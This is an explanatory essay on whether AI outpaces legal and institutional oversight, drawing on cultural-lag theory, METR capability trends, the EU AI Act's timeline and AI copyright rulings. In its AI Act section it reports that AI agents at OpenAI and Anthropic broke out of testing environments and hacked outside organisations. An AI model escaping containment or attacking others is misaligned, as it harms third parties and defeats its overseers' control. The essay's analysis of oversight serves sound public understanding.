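# Is AI outrunning human oversight and planetary limits in a way earlier technologies did not?

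## The claim that technology outruns the institutions overseeing it

Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to understand, check, correct or stop what a technology and its makers do. Societies exercise it through laws, regulators, courts and public debate. Scholars have argued for at least a century that oversight falls behind when technology changes quickly, and the argument now centres on artificial intelligence (AI). Many who make it add that AI is improving faster than any institution can respond, on a planet with limited room for further growth, and that the present is therefore an unprecedented turning point.

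Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model on very large amounts of text and other data instead of writing it line by line. The same model can then draft a contract, write software or analyse an experiment. Because of this breadth, economists often class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the economy and that prompts many further inventions.

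### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn put the argument in a testable form, which he called cultural lag. He separated material things, such as houses, factories and machines, from the customs, laws and institutions people use to adjust to them. These parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. New machines usually come first, and laws suited to the old ones stay in force for years. Ogburn called the interval a period of maladjustment.

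Ogburn's main test case was compensation for injured workers in the United States. Before factories, people worked with simple tools and had few accidents, and courts could sensibly look for the person whose negligence had caused an injury. Railways and powered machinery multiplied the injuries. Injured workers still had to sue, though, and an employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Laws giving injured workers nearly automatic compensation spread through the states only after 1910. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870 and had them by about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He calculated that about 300,000 men in industrial jobs died in accidents from 1870 to 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s had held throughout.

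The end of such a lag is easy to date because legislatures record when laws take effect, but the beginning is harder to date. Ogburn had no early accident statistics, so he used miles of railway, tons of coal and numbers of industrial workers instead. Even with perfect figures, someone has to decide how many injuries warrant a new law. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's history, critics attacked it as subjective, but it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while looking impartial. The length of the lag also depended on politics. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, some thirty years before most American states, though their factories used similar machines.

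Ogburn thought that material change would speed up because inventions build on earlier inventions, and that lags would accumulate, perhaps until a revolution cleared away many of them at once. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* offers a milder reading, in which new lags appear as societies eliminate old ones, so the total need not grow. The concept revived briefly when atomic power arrived, around the time that the mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay that technology was running out of room on a finite Earth.

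The best-known version of this claim comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson. At a Harvard event with James Watson on 9 September 2009, the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson said it would if we are honest and smart, but that the real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", as Harvard Magazine's *An Intellectual Entente* recorded. He called this combination terrifically dangerous and close to a point of crisis.

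Wilson was thinking of the natural world, though writers on AI often borrow his line. The Harvard Gazette's *Settle down, warns E.O. Wilson* (2010) reported that when he repeated the contrast the following April, he spoke of godlike power over nature and the folly of destroying species. His remark also contains no measurements. Taken literally, its claim that our institutions are medieval is wrong, because drug regulators, aviation authorities and environmental agencies are mostly creations of the twentieth century.

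Legal scholars have worked with a narrower idea, the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. A standard reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection that Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) edited after several years of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Gary Marchant, a law professor there, argued that the gap was widening because computing power and knowledge of genetics were growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react than a few decades earlier.

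One of his examples concerns ozone, a component of smog. In 1990 the US Congress set a graduated scale of requirements for states with too much ozone, based on the ozone standard then in force. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standard every few years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the scale no longer made sense.

Andrew Askland argues in his introduction to the same collection that law should keep up with technology because judges and legislators apply principles to facts, and people who misunderstand the facts will apply good principles badly. Waiting also makes regulation harder, since a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its harms and hard to change afterwards. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Some lawyers reject the premise that law should keep up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for example, defends legal restraint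 however fast technology moves.

Statements of the pacing problem also differ in strength. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, uses the term for a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. Marchant and colleagues were less fatalistic. Their remedies include faster rule-making, specialised courts and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, proposals that would make little sense if the law could never catch up.

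### The argument as people now make it about AI

One of the fullest statements of this claim about AI is Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He argues that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works for days or weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks such a system could be one or two years away, but might take considerably longer.

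Amodei bases this forecast partly on how predictably models have improved over about a decade as developers gave them more computing power and training. He adds that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next models. He suggests that within a year or two, one generation of AI might build the next by itself.

Amodei's reasons for thinking AI is unlike earlier technologies come mainly in a discussion of jobs. About 250 years ago, he recalls, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. Machines took over most of the farm work, and people moved into factories and later into offices. They could do so because the machines replaced only a small part of what humans can do. AI, he argues, covers a wide range of mental abilities, perhaps all of them, so it would also be good at the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. It is also arriving faster. These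 arguments are about labour markets and don't by themselves show that AI is harder to oversee, since a technology could be very hard on workers and still be fairly easy to inspect.

In a January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because other companies or authoritarian states would continue. He asked for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and for limits on chip exports that would give democracies a few years' margin. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

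The mismatch in speed between technology and institutions is central to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from hardly managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI firms, while Congress can take several years to pass one law.

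Amodei gives two reasons why little happened in 2023 and 2024. Most policymakers saw AI as one more consumer product, and even people who expected far more from it could not tell what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thinks the excuse no longer holds, and for him the turning point was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious risks to computer security. Policymakers are now more willing to act, but he worries that their early steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block a dangerous release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

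Institutions can fall behind technology by permitting too little as well as too much. In the same essay, Amodei also fears that regulators will hold up the many treatments he expects AI to produce. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

His position on slowing down has since shifted somewhat. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), by October he was discussing how democracies might pace AI development, though he thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited this and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement were unlikely.

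Amodei has a stake in how people see AI, and Quartz read the January essay partly as a positioning statement. His warning that his product may soon outthink every Nobel laureate also advertises it. But he is asking for rules that would let a government block his own company's releases, and the basic complaint about speed does not depend on his word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which does not come from an AI company, also says that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

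### Three claims inside the argument

People who say that AI is outrunning our institutions may mean that oversight lags behind AI, that the lag is growing, or that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Often they mean all three. The passage in the *International AI Safety Report* supports only the first claim. Ogburn's prediction that lags would accumulate and Marchant's point about slowing legislatures both concern the second. Amodei argues for the third from the breadth of AI's abilities, but mostly about the future. He considers cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best comparison for now, and says only that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear material.

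A lag can be real without AI being anything new in kind. Some current rules apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by spending more computing power at the moment of use, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the rule-makers assumed. Oversight has slipped behind AI in this case, and it has done so in the same way as the ozone law of 1990, when legislators tied a rule to a measure that later stopped fitting. Smog is not a revolutionary technology. (Amodei's own proposal for mandatory testing also starts from a threshold of computing power.)

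Showing a lag would require dates like those Ogburn collected, for when an ability or a harm appeared and when a rule that dealt with it took effect. It would also require a standard for what counts as dealing with it. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* set out to measure the delay for AI but found no agreed definition of adequate regulation, a difficulty Ogburn also faced. This matters less where nearly everyone accepts that a harm is serious and no rule yet covers it, so those are the cases to look for. Cases in which existing law already covered the harm, or a rule arrived before it, would count against the claim.

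A widening gap is harder to establish, because a fast technology and a slow legislature do not by themselves produce one. Suppose that a law always takes three years and that AI's abilities, on some scale, double every year. Each law then faces systems eight times as capable as those its drafters knew. That is bad, but equally bad for every law, because the delay stays at three years and the ratio at eight, even though the absolute amount of ability added during the wait keeps rising. Slower lawmaking would increase both the delay and the ratio, while faster doubling would increase only the ratio. AI that helps to build better AI could speed up the doubling, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes institutions falling behind among the possible results of such an acceleration. The useful evidence is therefore repeated measurements of AI's rate of improvement and of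 how long institutions take to respond.

Showing that AI differs in kind would require comparing it with earlier technologies at a similar stage and finding a feature that they lacked and that matters for oversight. One candidate is AI's part in its own development. Another is its breadth, if that breadth causes testing, licensing and liability to fail for AI after people eventually made them work for aircraft and medicines. If those tools work about as well for AI, after a similar delay, then AI is a difficult case of a familiar problem.

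## How fast AI improves and how long laws take

One of the most cited measures of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has revised it several times since.

### How METR measures a time horizon

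In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues started with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, picking which of four files is a particular kind of program, takes a person three seconds. Writing a short program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Getting a thirtyfold speedup from a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours.

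METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

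p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals the time horizon h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this step does not use release dates. METR plots the horizons against release dates only afterwards, so the method does not build in the growth that the chart shows.

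The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. "Half the time" is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

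In the March 2025 paper, time horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They had doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts were much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).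 Her January guess now looks quite good, though the tasks have changed since.

### The EU's AI Act, date by date

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious law to compare with these figures because it is broad, covers frontier models, and has a date for each stage.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
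| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal that includes general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Expected opening of formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | 68 or 69 |

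The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose AI, which can be put to many uses, did not fit this scheme. Member states had begun to discuss it before ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT's success made it central to the negotiations, and Parliament added specific duties for its makers in June 2023. As late as that November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy wanted these companies to regulate themselves. The final text requires all makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful ones also to assess and reduce serious risks.

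The EU reached its political deal a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, which was quick for the EU and possible because a suitable bill had already been proposed. Enforcement began 44 months after the release, partly because legislators built two years of delay into the law. Companies had a year after the law entered into force before the duties on new general-purpose models began, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. Those two years make up nearly two-fifths of the time between proposal and enforcement.

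The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, but other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The first test of those powers came almost immediately. During the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that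 the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A fine could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

### Ten doublings during one law

The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to final adoption in May 2024, so 36 months is a reasonable round figure for a major law. A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(36/d) in 36 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. A doubling time of seven months gives just over five doublings, or a factor of about 35.

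The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, d, because d is in the exponent. Even the fairly narrow confidence interval on METR's older trend, 166 to 240 days, allows growth of about 24 to 97 times over 36 months. No one knows whether a doubling time of 3.6 months will last for three years. If it did, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 27,600 hours, or nearly fourteen years of one person's full-time work. METR could not time people on tasks of that length, so the measure would stop working long before the law was finished.

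Past growth is safer to rely on than a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes. The rise from there to 27 hours is about 400-fold in 44 months, which is also how long the EU took to get from ChatGPT to enforcement. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Still, growth by a factor of hundreds has already happened while the EU made one set of rules.

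### Why this is not a thousandfold rise in power

Doubling the length of a task does not necessarily double its difficulty, so the chart does not directly measure how good AI is. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, by METR's account, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. They estimated that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

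This correction lowers the 400-fold figure somewhat, since nearly three of its almost nine doublings fall in that easy stretch. It affects the current trend less, because Nguyen and Fithian found that above thirty minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Reliability makes a larger difference. In the 2025 paper, the tasks that a model completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed half the time. If five is typical, β in the formula above is about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR says that it has too few suitable tasks to measure success rates so high. But it suggests that a model with a 27-hour horizon is still far from doing 27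 hours of work that nobody needs to check.

METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come with full instructions, and in the main series a computer can score them. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. When METR tried a few real tasks from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. An AI with a horizon of a day by an outsider's time may therefore have a horizon of only a few hours by the time of an employee who knows the system.

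In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures from inside the AI companies to make this point. He reports that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80 percent success, are 33 times longer than OpenAI found for its own research work and 41 times longer than Google found. METR would expect some of this gap, since it says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, and it challenges the extension of METR's trend to all research more than it challenges the measurements themselves.

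The evidence is mixed on whether AI improves as fast at messy work as at tidy work, which matters more here than the level it has reached. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and again found roughly exponential trends, from very different starting levels. The recent acceleration may be narrower. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

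METR's November update included some work without easily checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure is therefore good evidence about software and similar work with checkable answers. Models are also improving at research judgement, management and law, but how fast is much less certain.

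The estimated growth rate holds up well against errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis allowing for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in those times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the results.

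Danger is even harder to judge from the chart. A model that usually fails to break into a bank may already be a serious threat, because an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, whereas an AI running a power station needs to succeed nearly always. A small gain that takes a model past some threshold, such as the ability to design a working weapon, could matter more than several doublings elsewhere. The time horizon also doesn't measure what safeguards a model has, who can obtain it, how many copies are running, or what it tends to do unprompted. The agents that escaped in the summer caused concern because of what they did, which would have been unacceptable whatever their time horizon.

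### Governments that acted within months

Some governments have moved much faster than the EU did with the AI Act. On 7 October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Parts of the rules took effect the same day. Officials could act this quickly because a 2018 export control law left the details to them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions that fell just within the limits, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023. The update took a year, which is slow compared with a 3.6-month doubling but much faster than passing a new law.

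At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through the chatbot. It relied on existing privacy law and lifted the order about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. China published draft rules for generative AI that April and had them in force by 15 August.

The United Kingdom announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models in April 2023. By November it had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Others rely on the institute's technical work. For example, METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a free program the institute developed, as METR explained in January 2026. But Parliament has not given the institute power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on the companies'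 agreement.

Rules made quickly can also be reversed quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The EU's years of negotiation produced a law, the AI Act, that would be much harder to undo.

### Time, staff, access, legal power or will

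Regulators with enough delegated power can act within one or two of AI's doubling periods, so lack of time is mostly a problem for governments that need a new law first. Legislators can reduce that problem by letting officials adjust details later, as the AI Act does in places. For example, the Commission can change the training-compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses the most serious risks.

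Testing a model takes weeks rather than years. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent fixing broken runs and checking whether the model cheated. Releases are further apart than that. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR still skips some models because it has limited capacity, which more staff would help with. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

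More staff would not entirely solve the problem of finding hard enough tasks. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January set, and METR estimated the rest. When Opus 4.6 came out, its horizon was about twelve hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of expert work and probably cost over a million dollars. If the number of tasks stays the same, that cost doubles whenever the horizon does. A government could easily afford it for now. It is harder to make sure that someone starts building the next set of tasks before it is needed.

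Access is a tighter limit, since outside testers see mainly what companies choose to show them. METR saw a good deal of internal evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern and would be a good argument for showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence. Because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

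In the EU's case against the two companies, the Commission's legal power may matter more than its speed. The AI Act exempts research, and the escapes happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law covers them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same dispute among lawyers. If the doubters are right, the Commission would have had no case even if it had acted the day after the first breach. The gap would come from the Act's scope, which was decided when most people pictured AI harming the public only after a company had put it on sale.

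Political will is the hardest of these to measure, because governments seldom admit to lacking it. The lack showed when three large member states resisted in November 2023, and when legislators allowed two years before enforcement. Both delays had decent reasons, since European companies were trying to catch up with American ones and the Commission needed time to prepare for a job that no regulator had done before. But neither happened because laws couldn't be written faster. The speed of lawmaking won't determine whether the investigations open in December or January either, because that is now up to the Commission.

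## Whether law really falls behind technology

Much of the delay in the EU came from political choices. Some scholars go further and reject what they call the law-lag narrative, the idea that law trails behind technology. The best known is Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's program on science, technology and society. She argues that law helps to make technologies because it settles who may own, sell and profit from them.

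### How law helps to make a technology

One of Jasanoff's examples in *Making Order* (2007) is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium that a General Electric engineer had altered. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a ruling on patents would not stop scientists from exploring the unknown "any more than Canute could command the tides", which made the Court sound as if it had little influence on research. But the decision had turned a living thing into a new kind of property, and Jasanoff argues that it opened the way to new investment and research.

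She thinks the narrative survives partly because of how judges and scientists justify their work. Judges rely on statutes and past cases, so when they do something new they have reason to make it look old. Scientists win prizes and patents for novelty, so they have reason to make their work look new. Anyone who takes both groups at their word will see fast science and slow law. This explains why people might see a lag where there is none, but it doesn't rule out real lags. Ogburn's dates for workers' compensation don't depend on how judges wrote their opinions.

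Jasanoff prefers to say that law and science produce each other, which she calls "co-production". She finds that US courts have often favoured whoever looked like the innovator in biotechnology cases. California's supreme court, for example, ruled that patients do not own the cells doctors remove from them, so researchers who profit from those cells need not share the money. In a series of lectures at Oxford in November 2025, she still rejected the idea that law inevitably lags behind technology, according to *Science, Technology and the Law* (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2026).

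Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply the critique to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a summer 2023 essay in The New Atlantis. They compare AI to a horse that governments bred and raised and now say has bolted. Canada and France had national programmes to promote AI by the late 2010s, and Britain gave tax breaks to companies working on it. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, with Google, Amazon and Intel among its partners.

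Governments also chose to regulate lightly. In 2016 President Obama said that "a thousand flowers should bloom" and that governments should do little at such an early stage. A group of 52 experts set up by the EU, at least 26 of whom had ties to large technology companies, produced a checklist that AI developers could use to assess themselves. The first draft of the AI Act then left out general-purpose AI, and Doezema and Frahm attribute the omission partly to lobbying by those companies. They therefore call it a fantasy that ChatGPT "broke" the EU's plan, as a Politico commentary put it.

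The omission from the AI Act is their best evidence, because the gap can be traced to a decision. Their suggestion that governments have long been designing AI's course is less convincing, because officials who funded AI in 2017 did not know what chatbots would be able to do five years later. Their history also shows governments promoting AI promptly and restraining it slowly, which is still a lag in oversight, though with a different cause from the one usually given.

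What governments should do next depends on why they are slow. If technology is too fast for them, they can only try to speed up. If they are slow because they have put growth first, they could attach conditions to their funding or ask for safety tests before a product goes on sale. They may also have powers they don't use. Jasanoff and two colleagues give an example in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). The US National Institutes of Health can step in over patents on inventions it has paid for, but by then it had never done so, even where high prices kept patients from getting treatment.

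### When a new technology needs new law

Lawyers have argued for decades about how far a new technology needs its own rules. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, compared internet law to "the law of the horse". People buy horses, race them and get kicked by them, but lawyers handle these disputes with the general law of contracts and injuries, so nobody needs a separate law of horses. Early specialists in internet law replied that the internet was different in all of these areas at once.

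Their side of the debate became known as technological exceptionalism. *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017), by the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, takes its definition of the term from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo calls a technology exceptional if its arrival in ordinary life requires systematic change to the law, either to preserve the existing balance of values or, where necessary, to replace it. He argued in 2015 that robots would qualify because they can act physically on the world and adapt their behavior, and because people tend to treat them as if they were alive. Jack Balkin of Yale objected to calling any such features "essential", since what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and that keeps changing.

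Jones tested exceptionalism against history. She reasons that if technology drives law, the same invention should strain the law in the same way everywhere and lead to similar legal changes. She found no invention that fits this pattern. Printers in China had movable type four hundred years before Gutenberg, but kept using carved woodblocks until the nineteenth century. The internet reached Europe and America at about the same time. But in 1996 the United States freed websites from most liability for what their users post, while other countries hold a site responsible once it knows the material is illegal.

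Her clearest example is the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it. Canada's patent law has almost identical wording, but its supreme court refused in 2002 to allow patents on higher animals. American lawyers had come to see the mouse as just another useful composition of matter, while the Canadian judges did not see the same mouse that way.

Jones concludes that lawyers should give up exceptionalism. Her cases do show that a technology can't determine what the law will be. But Calo's definition requires only that the old rules stop working, and countries can still reach different answers because they start with different values. The OncoMouse seems to meet that test in a small way, because the US Patent Office and Canada's courts each had to decide whether an animal could be an invention, which neither country's patent law had clearly settled.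 Jones herself accepts that it can be reasonable to start from a technology, find the problem it causes and propose a legal change.

The title of Balkin's blog post *Law lives through categories; technology disrupts categories* (2013) may be a more useful guide. An old legal category works as long as the facts it depends on are present. American hacking law dates from the 1980s and depends on "unauthorised access" to a computer. In *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025), an interview with the Estonian security think tank ICDS, Calo explains that someone can now make a driverless car misread a stop sign by putting small stickers on the sign. Nobody has broken into the car's computer, so the old category does not cover the attack. Ordinary theft law would still work if the same person stole the car.

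Calo has since moved some way towards his critics. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, that people merely perceive technology as different from other social forces, such as religion. He also thinks that American law can move quickly when people care enough. The country banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and, in his telling, reversed itself less than a decade later. (It was nearly fifteen years, from January 1919 to December 1933, which is a less encouraging figure.)

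Nevada's law on driverless cars is a better example of fast lawmaking and its drawbacks. Legislators wrote it at Google's request and had Google's car in mind, so they applied it to any car in which a computer did what a driver would normally do. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that this covered self-parking and adaptive cruise control, and that they would need special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Nevada had to repeal the law and start again within a year. The law had not lagged behind the technology, since driverless cars were not yet on sale, but legislators had assumed that the technology would only take the form they had first seen.

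### Copyright law and the training of AI

Copyright is a good test of whether old law can handle AI. Developers copied huge numbers of books, articles and images to train their models, usually without asking. Congress has passed no law specifically about this, so courts have had to apply fair use, a long-standing American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

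The first appeal court to rule on the question, the federal Third Circuit, treated it as routine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material taken from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Much of that material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. On 29 September 2026 the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

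The ruling supports Jasanoff and Easterbrook, because a court applied old categories to a new technology and reached a clear answer. But relying on existing law is not necessarily quicker than writing a new one. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled in 2023 that the use might be fair, then changed his mind in February 2025 and found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes, as the ABA Journal reported. By then ROSS was out of business. The appeal ruling came more than five and a half years after the suit began, which is longer than the EU took to get from proposing the AI Act to enforcing it.

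The ruling did not settle the larger issue either. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS's tool did not generate text, that legal summaries involve relatively little creativity, and that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. Some lawyers also think the court got the law wrong. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

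In June 2025, two judges in California found that training generative AI was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought in August 2024, the judge ruled that training Claude was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which began in July 2023, Meta won largely because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm to their market, and the judge added that such copying would often be illegal. *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that later cases will depend on their own facts.

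Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected complaints that the sum was too small. It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The case took 23 months from lawsuit to final approval, which is reasonably quick for litigation of this size. The authors obtained compensation under a law that nobody wrote with AI in mind, but no ruling that developers need permission to train on books. Because the case settled, no appeal court will use it to decide that question.

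### Harms that lawsuits reach too late

A lawsuit was a very good remedy in the Anthropic case. The authors knew that their books had been copied and who had copied them. Their loss was mostly financial, so a payment two years later could largely make up for it, and Anthropic could afford to pay. Lawsuits can also prevent future harm, since every other developer now knows what a pirated library may cost.

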